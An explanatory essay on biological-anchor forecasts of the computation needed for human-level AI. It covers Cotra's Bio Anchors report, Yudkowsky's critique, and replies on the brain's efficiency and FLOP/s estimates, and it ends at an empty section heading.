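# Can the Brain or Evolution Tell Us How Much Computation Human-Level AI Needs?

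## From a biological quantity to a date for human-level AI

A biological anchor is a quantity estimated from biology, most often the number of operations a human brain performs each second, that forecasters use to guess how much computation human-level AI will need. They combine that guess with a trend in the price of computing to get a date. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI at around 2010. The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. Readers usually call it Bio Anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, noted in 2022 that, anecdotally, people in AI governance were already using the report's results.

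The best-known attack came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, or AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This difference seldom affects the argument over the method.

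### Units, and the difference between running and training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of those operations it performs per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds therefore performs 10^18 FLOP in total. Because the quantities are so large and uncertain, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 is ten thousand times 10^23, a difference of four orders of magnitude.

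Most current AI systems are neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. It is given a million labelled photographs, guesses at each, and after each guess changes its internal wiring a little so that it does better on similar pictures. Running the model means using it after training. Training happens once and is measured in total FLOP, while running continues for as long as anyone uses the model and is measured in FLOP per second. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

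The brain's operations per second roughly correspond to the computation needed to run a model. Training compute, meaning all the operations that go into producing the model, has a less obvious counterpart in biology. It might be the computation one brain does while a child grows up, or everything evolution did to produce a brain that can learn as a child's does. Moravec compared only running speeds, the brain's and a supercomputer's. Cotra's report is about training, and most of its complexity comes from having to decide what counts as the brain's training.

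### The inference in three steps

Forecasts of this family share one form, and the simplest of Cotra's anchors shows it well.

1. *Estimate a biological quantity.* Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s (Moravec's was 10^13 operations per second). A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. The product is 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime of thought.
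2. *Treat that quantity, usually after an adjustment, as the computation AI needs.* Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, which gives 10^27. Her reasons were that existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, that human artefacts tend to cost more to make than their natural counterparts, and that babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She describes the choice of a thousand as somewhat arbitrary.
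3. *Find when somebody could afford that much.* The forecaster extends the trends in computing prices and budgets until the two lines meet, and reads off the year.

Neuroscience provides evidence for the first step and economic trends for the third. The second step rests on a judgement about how human engineering compares with biology, and no measurement settles it directly.

### Bio Anchors

Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford to train a single transformative model by scaling up the methods of 2020. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. Scott Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that she thought the change would more probably come from many interacting systems, much as the industrial revolution came from many technologies, but she found it useful to estimate the cost of a single large training run.

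To estimate the computation required, Cotra set out six hypotheses about which biological quantity is the right guide. The lifetime anchor is the one worked through above, with one correction. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, and if that amount or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore reduced the probability of low estimates, which raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

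The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system about like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. She did not claim to have investigated the inputs closely.

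Three further hypotheses, the neural-network anchors, carry most of the weight in her forecast. They take only the brain's speed from biology and get the rest from the behaviour of existing networks:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, which she centred on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α training examples, with K and α estimated from theory and experience with existing networks. Because α is about 0.8, the number of examples grows with model size, but less than proportionally. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it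 takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

Cotra considered an example far below human level, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour of play. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 65 billion such hours of training, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. She estimated that this would have cost $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

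Cotra was least sure about H. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, but evolution could select among brains only after animals had reproduced or failed to. If transformative AI needs abilities that evolution selected over generations, such as learning new skills efficiently, one training example might take months or years of simulated experience. But the horizon may be shorter if long tasks can be broken into short ones, or if human feedback can substitute for distant consequences. Cotra could not choose among horizons from one second to many years, so she split the range into three parts and used a log-uniform distribution within each, which gives every order of magnitude in that part the same probability.

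The genome anchor keeps the model's speed and the long horizon but replaces P with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. It is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. Fewer parameters require fewer training examples, so the total computation is well below that of the long-horizon network.

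The medians and weights below come from Cotra's July 2020 text. Each weight is the probability she gave to that anchor being the best guide to the minimum computation needed.

| Anchor | What sets the figure | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed; about 32 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
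| Genome | Brain's speed; bytes in the genome; years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed; about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed; about a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| No anchor suffices | | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

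In the last row, Cotra reserved a tenth of her probability for the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough with 2020 methods. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century. She thought 25% was also defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. She was less firm about how to divide the other 90%, saying that the division depends on intuitions that vary from person to person.

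Other accounts give different numbers. Epoch AI lists a median of 10^32 and a weight of 15% for the short-horizon anchor, and a median of 10^37 and a weight of 20% for the long-horizon anchor. Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10^45. Some of these differences may reflect changes between drafts, since Cotra warned in the 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the estimates were still "very much in flux".

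To turn FLOP into years, Cotra extended three trends, which Epoch AI summarises as follows. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Every two to three years, algorithmic progress halves the computation needed to reach the same result. After 2025, the amount developers will spend on a training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, here 2020. While all three trends hold, the effective compute a developer can afford grows tenfold in about two and a half years. An error of one order of magnitude in an anchor therefore moves the date by only a few years, which is how anchors thirteen orders of magnitude apart can feed a single forecast whose median falls within this century.

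That median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that she had also estimated a probability of roughly 15% by 2036. By 2022, she had moved her own median to 2040.

### Three claims inside one objection

Critics often complain that estimates from biology are a trick. That complaint combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

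One objection is that people have forecast AI from biology before and the forecasts failed. Anyone can check this by comparing those forecasts with what happened. A poor record would be a reason for suspicion, but the fault could lie either in the method or in particular inputs, such as too low an estimate of the brain's computation or a comparison that left out training.

Another objection is that the comparison is irrelevant in principle. Yudkowsky says the timing of AGI depends on three factors: the computing power available, the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the function that gives the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the function, and ignorance of any one factor is enough to spoil the prediction. His objection doesn't depend on how accurate past forecasts were.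 In his essay, an invented conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, the character representing Yudkowsky concedes in 1988 that strong AI might well arrive around 2010, but maintains that Moravec's reasoning would still be broken if it did.

The remaining claim is that the figures can be adjusted to give any answer. A forecaster chooses a biological anchor, such as the brain's speed, the computation a brain does during childhood, the size of the genome, or the computation done over the history of animal life. The forecaster then chooses a multiplier, and may make both choices already having a sense of which dates sound reasonable. This objection could hold even if biology does constrain AI and one of the anchors is correct, because nobody would know in advance which one to trust.

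### The main positions

Yudkowsky holds that the missing requirement for human-level AI is knowledge of how to build a mind, and that a builder who had it could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a different kind of AI method before the existing kind succeeded.

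Cotra holds that the anchors, weighted by judgement, give a usable probability distribution over dates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy at the time, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics name but defends the method as a way of bounding timelines. A stronger defence is that computation predicts capability in both brains and machines. Bio Anchors contains a mild version of this argument. On Cotra's figures, the models of 2020 should have been well short of mice in ability and only somewhat ahead of bees, and she thought this roughly matched what people saw.

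The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected on other grounds, arguing that the elaborate model depended essentially on one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-running growth in chip performance per dollar, would continue. Alexander, writing with six years of hindsight, defends the framework but rejects its date. He thinks Cotra was right that growing computation would drive AI progress, but that her forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

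## The objection that machines and brains use computation too differently to compare

Yudkowsky thinks AGI's eventual arrival is predictable because people keep working on the problem, they make slow progress, and human brains prove that a solution exists. He thinks the date is much harder to predict because it depends on all three factors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and forecasters can graph only one of them.

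### Three factors and one graph

Let H be the hardware available, K the state of knowledge, and R the hardware needed at a given level of knowledge. In this notation, which Yudkowsky does not use himself, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The left side rises as computers improve and the right side falls as researchers learn more, so at some point the two should cross. Moravec predicted H almost exactly. He expected supercomputers to match his figure for the brain by about 2010, and they did in 2008. But nobody has a graph of K, or even a sensible unit to measure it in, and when Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had built an AGI that could provide even one value of R.

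Suppose known methods are estimated to need 10^27 FLOP to produce AGI, the largest affordable training run is 10^24 FLOP, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every two and a half years. Extending the trend gives a date seven and a half years away. That date can be wrong even if the hardware forecast is accurate. If someone discovers a method next year that needs only 10^24 FLOP, the correct date was next year. The trend gives no date if known methods would never produce AGI at any scale.

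Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law could not use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

The essay's fictional Moravec replies that his brain estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that this is only ten years of Moore's law, so a forecast of 2000 to 2020 would still be informative. Yudkowsky answers that there is no reason to centre the range on the brain. AGI might need more or less hardware than a brain, and he sees no grounds for treating the two as equally likely.

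Moravec's reply does limit the objection, though. Uncertainty about R weakens a forecast in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude R might span. R can be unknown without being uncertain by a factor of 10^20, and if any real connection between brains and machines narrowed it to a few orders of magnitude, a rough forecast would still be possible. Yudkowsky therefore also has to show that no such connection exists.

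### The 20-watt argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that an AGI will also need about 20 watts, or that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply that much power to a computer. Yudkowsky argues that if reasoning from comparable use of a resource were generally valid, it should work for energy as well as for computation. Because the energy forecast is absurd, he concludes that the general form of reasoning must be invalid.

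The natural response is that computers use energy very differently from brains. Yudkowsky says that they will use computation very differently too. The difference in energy use is obvious only because people know that neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. Nobody knows in comparable detail how a brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will. He thinks that anyone who learned these details would find comparing the two by computation as futile as comparing them by watts, and that people should allow for this before they learn the details.

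Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to evolution. In the essay, somebody in 2006 calculates that all brains before modern humans performed about 10^43 operations, and treats this as the amount of computation needed to invent intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that researchers who think up new designs and then train them use computation so differently from natural selection that the figure is irrelevant.

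In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. Because the Moon travels through space, the scientist extends the trend in ship length until ships are as big as the Moon and, with a little fudging, gets 2052. Ship size is easy to graph, but spaceflight depended on working out how rockets work.

Energy use would indeed have been a very poor guide to when people will build a machine that matches the brain. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the top-ranked supercomputer at 29.58 megawatts, more than a million times the roughly 25 watts it gives for the brain. *More than MACs* (2025) points out that comparing a processor's watts with the brain's also ignores how much work each does. But the brain's power supply can help to bound how much it computes. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit,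 and *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) uses it to calculate that 20 watts at body temperature could power at most about 10^22 irreversible operations per second. It also recounts a 1989 estimate by Ralph Merkle, who worked from the energy that nerve signals consume and arrived at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) by describing a world in which he would take an anchor based on power seriously. In that world:

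- analysts could separate the power that does useful computing from the power that goes to waste;
- AI performance improved systematically as useful power increased;
- machines were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use;
- AI was just starting to succeed at vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to write down as rules;
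- AI seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses;
- no better measure with similar properties was available.

Karnofsky argues that computation fits this description and power does not. Power fails the last condition in particular, since the main reason to expect more power to help is that it allows more computation. He also thinks human scientists are more likely to match the brain's efficiency with computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency with power, which depends on hardware. He accepts that people may reasonably reject the evolution-based figure of 10^43 as a median. But he finds it hard to see how the number could be irrelevant, since there is good reason to think humans can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

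The parallel doesn't prove Yudkowsky's argument, which works only if energy and computation are alike in the ways that matter for forecasting. Karnofsky names several ways in which they differ. Brains and chips use power by different mechanisms, but the 20-watt forecast fails mainly because the amount of computing a chip can do per watt has changed so much. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* estimates that in 2012 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, were six to seven orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain.

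Karnofsky's reply does not show that the capability gained per FLOP is any more stable. His conditions describe what neural networks had done over roughly a decade, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when the method changes. The comparison with insects is also weak evidence. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive, but Alexander asked what it was supposed to be impressive at, "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Karnofsky's reply makes the dispute depend on evidence rather than logic, and the evidence he had in 2021 was suggestive.

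Physiologists can measure the brain's 20 watts of power, but no instrument can measure its FLOP/s, because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) concludes that arithmetic measures cannot be applied to living neural networks until we know how neurons compute. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists complications such as the exact timing of signals and the chemistry around each cell, but still adopts 10^15 FLOP/s from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. As a comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* explains, Carlsmith estimated the FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks, not the computation the brain itself performs.

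That makes the figure less certain than a measurement, and published estimates range from Moravec's 10^13 to 10^18. But it also means that part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to the figure. Carlsmith estimated how much computation a machine would need, so his number already allows for the difference between neurons and chips, whereas the brain's power use of 20 watts does not. A supercomputer in the Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in detail, uses about 400,000 watts, according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024). If Carlsmith is right, a computer of about 10^15 FLOP/s could do what a brain does, provided that somebody knew how to program it. His estimate doesn't address that knowledge, which is Yudkowsky's second factor. It also covers only the running of a finished mind, so this reply to Yudkowsky doesn't extend to the anchors for training and evolution.

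A commenter on Karnofsky's reply restated Yudkowsky's view in terms of search. Evolution and human research follow different paths through a space of possible designs, and anyone who predicts the length of one path from the other must show that the two are related. Another commenter answered that they clearly are, because researchers know about brains and deep learning came partly from studying them. Some relation between the finished designs does seem likely, but it is harder to see one between the amounts of computation needed to find them, since copying a design can take far less computation than searching for it.

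### Why a mind might need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky goes further than calling estimates of the brain's computation irrelevant. He thinks a builder with enough knowledge could make human-level AI with less computation than the brain uses, and he gives three reasons.

One difference is serial speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does on the timescale of perception must take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor that performs 1,000 operations in sequence each second can imitate 1,000 slow processors that perform one each, but the slow processors cannot always imitate the fast one, because some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a word processor running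 on a computer that ticks only 100 times a second. It might need a billion processing cores, but this would not mean that word processing inherently needs that much computation.

Another reason is precision. Exact components can imitate noisy ones with little extra hardware, but the reverse takes a lot of redundancy. Neurons could be wired to add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but this would take more synapses than a chip needs transistors for the same addition.

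The last reason is that biology is inefficient, especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that produces the cell's chemical fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of nerve fibre after each signal, and Yudkowsky estimates that their computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows at their temperature. General intelligence is much younger than the neuron, so he expects its "software" to be even further from perfect.

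A character in the essay objects that general intelligence might be impossible without simulating every neurotransmitter molecule. Yudkowsky accepts that neuroscience could surprise him, for example by showing that slow chemical changes inside neurons matter and take a lot of computation to simulate. But he thinks it wildly implausible that evolution produced the most efficient possible way to compute a mind.

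Few of Yudkowsky's opponents need to deny this, because what an ideal builder could do is weak evidence of what the first successful one will do, who will probably know much less. Karnofsky read Yudkowsky as expecting AGI software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and said he would not bet on that for an AGI developed in the coming decades, whatever is possible in principle. Yudkowsky accepts that if the first AGI comes soon enough, it might come from a method as wasteful as present-day training.

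### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, disputes the claim that the brain is inefficient. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he writes that Yudkowsky is "completely out of his depth" on the physics. His earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* argues in detail that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limits for a conventional computer of its size.

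The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Cannell argues that no useful machine can operate at this limit, because a switch with so little energy flips at random about half the time. Making it reliable takes up to about 50 times as much energy. A synapse does more than a switch, performing something like multiplication with a continuous signal whose precision comes from averaging over many charged particles. Cannell calculates that the equivalent of 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. In his model, the wiring that makes up most of the brain must also use energy for every nanometre a signal travels. He puts the minimum at 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring and a similar amount for the synapses, and says the brain uses about 10 watts.

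Cannell also interprets the brain's slowness differently from Yudkowsky. Energy use rises with speed, so a brain running about a million times faster, at the speed of a chip, would need some 10 megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun. He argues that a slow machine with an enormous memory learns more than a fast machine with a small one for the same power. He takes the brain's ability to recognise an object in a dozen to a hundred steps as a sign that its circuits are near the minimum depth, whereas Yudkowsky had used much the same fact as evidence of a handicap. Cannell mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about precision, and says the case that the brain is inefficient is strong for tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

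Yudkowsky, whom the commenter spxtr quotes, answered that each signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell must then collect again, along with thousands of ions. Each step is irreversible, and he could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell's account of precision partly answers this, since it holds that the redundancy makes the signal precise. But *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) points out that nothing in physics requires multiplication to work this way. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. The energy that keeps a bit reliable is partly recoverable, and moving a bit need not use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries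 its data without using any. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers of the kind people can build now, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

His model of wiring has fared worse. A 2023 contest, with prize money partly from Cannell, invited people to check his physics. One winning entry calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable should lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at about 10. The organiser, a layman who had previously given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and called the wiring model "likely invalid", but still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

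Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument on the narrow question of thermodynamic limits. How far the brain falls short of the limit depends on what counts as an operation. If the brain performs 10^15 simple operations per second, it is a factor of about ten million below the limit of 10^22. *Energetics of the brain and AI* also considers a much more detailed count, which treats each synapse as a separate compartment and reduces the gap to a factor of about 17.

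None of this settles how many operations a mind needs. Yudkowsky offered energy as an example of biology's general sloppiness, and he would still have his arguments from serial speed and precision if the example failed. Even if it holds, it shows only that better hardware is possible, not better software. Energy is also unlikely to decide when the first AGI appears. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that algorithms as capable as the brain's have to come first. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that the world's entire power output could run about 250 million machines even if each used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain.

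Cannell's broader claim, that the brain's circuits and learning are also near-optimal, matters more for forecasting, but he admits that the evidence for it is softer. The evidence is largely that artificial networks resemble the brain. Networks trained on natural images, for example, develop features like those in the visual cortex. If he is right, the brain is an excellent anchor, because AI would need roughly the brain's computation to run and perhaps a lifetime's worth to train, which he puts at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years. In 2023, he therefore expected AGI to take about as much training computation as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That is far less than Cotra's central estimates, so an efficient brain would also have meant that her dates were too late. If the brain is instead very inefficient, a skilled builder would need less computation than it uses, and the date of AGI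 would depend mainly on when such builders appear.

### Can an estimate be both uninformative and too high?

Yudkowsky says that Cotra's estimate tells people almost nothing and that it is predictably too high. Near the end of his essay, the character who represents Open Philanthropy asks how both can be true.

If the method Cotra describes would probably work with about as much computation as she estimates, her figure is a soft upper bound, meaning an amount that would probably be enough. It is then fair to expect that someone will find a method that needs less computation first, but the bound is still informative. If the method might not work at all, AGI could take more computation than she estimates, or arrive later, and there is no basis for calling her figure predictably too high.

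Yudkowsky said that anyone could have seen in 2006 that the estimate of 10^43 operations for evolution was too large. He argued that rerunning evolution appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and that somebody was bound to find a method that needed less computation, since knowledge rarely goes backwards. He expected Cotra's estimate to prove too large for the same reason. But he also suspected that a GPT-type network scaled up to the size she proposed would stop improving well short of human intelligence.

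By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a critic in 1988 should have told Moravec that his figure was too high and that AGI would therefore come before 2010. Alexander notes that Moravec in fact expected AI too early. Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight, and recalls that in his youth he did hope to see AGI by 2005. He now thinks that in 1999, when he was nineteen, Moravec's figure should have counted for almost nothing in his beliefs and that the correct answer was "I don't know".

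He then concedes that "there's some justice" in the dilemma. He thinks the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model of AI progress leads him to think Cotra's dates are too late.

This is consistent. If someone drew the year 2300 out of a hat, it would carry no information about AGI, but a person with independent reasons to expect AGI by 2040 could still call it too late. The concession does mean that Yudkowsky can no longer use his attack on biological anchors as a reason to expect AGI sooner. That expectation now rests on his own model, and he reveals little of it. He declines to name a median year and says only that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. He also says that part of his indignation came from Platt's law, the quip that forecasters always put AI thirty years away.

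Even if the objection holds, R should fall over time, because once some method works, later methods will tend to need less computation. But a forecaster can't infer from this how high the requirement starts or how fast it will fall.

### Between evolution's search and one brain

For readers who insist on anchoring to biology, Yudkowsky suggests a method he considers slightly better. He describes a scale from the computation evolution used to invent brains to the computation of a single brain. The less people know about building minds, the closer they are to the evolution end of the scale.

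Yudkowsky suggests that someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer and only the knowledge of the time might have had to run a vast tournament between programs until intelligent ones emerged, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. By 2020, researchers had gradient descent, a training method that improves a network through many small corrections. Yudkowsky thinks this lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to the computation of a single brain. He expects the requirement to keep falling because there are large rewards for finding methods that need less computation.

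Ten orders of magnitude below 10^43 is 10^33, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. The other end of the scale is less clear. Yudkowsky describes it as the computation needed to run one brain, but that is a rate, and comparing it with a total requires a length of time. Alexander takes him to mean a human childhood, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP on Cotra's figures. On that reading, gradient descent had covered ten of the nineteen orders of magnitude by 2020. The remaining nine would take about 75 years at the pace Cotra assumed for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky thinks a change to a different kind of method could make this happen much faster.

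One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* objected that Bio Anchors already does this. That is largely true, since Cotra's anchors include a lifetime and the whole of evolution, with most of the weight in between. Her model also lets the requirement fall over time, but only at a steady rate. Yudkowsky's version allows sudden jumps but gives no way to estimate their size or timing.

He has little faith in the argument. He calls it "nothing but a clever argument" for people who are going to make the underlying mistake anyway, and prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He also advises against using the scale to predict dates, because some researchers may already know the next method and have told nobody. The two ends of the scale are nineteen orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to nearly half a century of possible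 dates at the rate Cotra expected effective compute to grow.

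## The charge that any target can be made to fit

A forecaster who anchors AI forecasts to biology can choose which quantity to count and how finely to count it, from nerve signals down to proteins and molecules. If machines reach one target and human-level AI does not appear, the forecaster can say a larger target was the right one. Critics conclude that the method predicts nothing because it can fit any outcome.

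### How one target replaced another

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents the method's history as a series of replaced targets. Moravec's target in 1988 was the speed of one brain, 10^13 operations per second, which he compared with the fastest supercomputers. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil raised the figure to 2 × 10^16. He also switched from supercomputers to $1,000 computers, which he predicted would match a brain in 2023. An anonymous forecaster in 2006 thought Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not to create one, and proposed evolution's 10^43 operations instead. Cotra's main anchors then replaced evolution with the training of a brain-sized network. In the dialogue, the later forecasters say they have corrected an earlier mistake, and Yudkowsky replies that they have only changed which biological quantity they estimate.

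He does allow that an argument with one faulty step may work once somebody repairs it. Earlier failures therefore justify suspicion of a new version, but not certainty that it is wrong.

The history fits the charge only loosely. Different people set these targets, so nobody kept moving their own target. Of the dates Yudkowsky lists, only Moravec's had passed by 2020. The latest target was also lower than the one it replaced, since the median of Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is more than eight orders of magnitude below 10^43.

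There was also good evidence for counting training. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that one image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Anyone forecasting systems that learn has to count training computation, whether or not Moravec's date turned out to be right. Carlsmith adds that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew hardware was not enough. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil gave a whole chapter to software.

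### How uncertain the brain figure is

Most of Cotra's anchors still start from the computing speed of one brain. To estimate that speed, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation would reproduce the brain's signalling in enough detail to match its performance. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s and the high values a little over 10^17, roughly the range he finds plausible.

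That range depends on what a model has to track. Carlsmith thinks learning fits within the same allowance, though he calls it one of the largest uncertainties. He expects glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, to less than double the total, since they are about as numerous as neurons and use far less energy. But his count assumes a synapse needs computation only when a signal arrives. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

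The functional method takes a task that machines can already do, estimates what share of the brain does the same task, and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith applied it to an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP/s when it processes ten pictures a second. He had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to become fully human-level. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and compares the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Different guesses gave answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

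One of the other two methods uses the brain's energy supply to set a rough ceiling of about 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s. The other uses the rate at which the brain's parts communicate. With this method, the research group AI Impacts estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check that estimate.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain with the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts he met may have leaned towards low figures. Some of them assume that simple models suffice until evidence shows otherwise, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until somebody shows that it does not. There is too little evidence to tell which assumption is better. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since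 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

More detailed simulation gives much higher numbers. Carlsmith's survey of the literature includes these:

- Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.
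- The neuroscientist Henry Markram put a very detailed simulation at 10^18 FLOP/s in 2012, and a molecular one at about 4 × 10^29 in 2018.
- In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to cost between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

These figures answer different questions, although a forecaster free to choose among them all could defend almost any date. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Replicating every scratch on the old bridge would take more work, but it isn't necessary for crossing the river. In the same way, the computation needed to simulate every molecule matters to a forecaster only if the brain's performance depends on that much detail. For the question the anchors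 are meant to answer, the uncertainty is closer to four orders of magnitude than thirty, with some chance that the true figure is higher.

### Brette's objection

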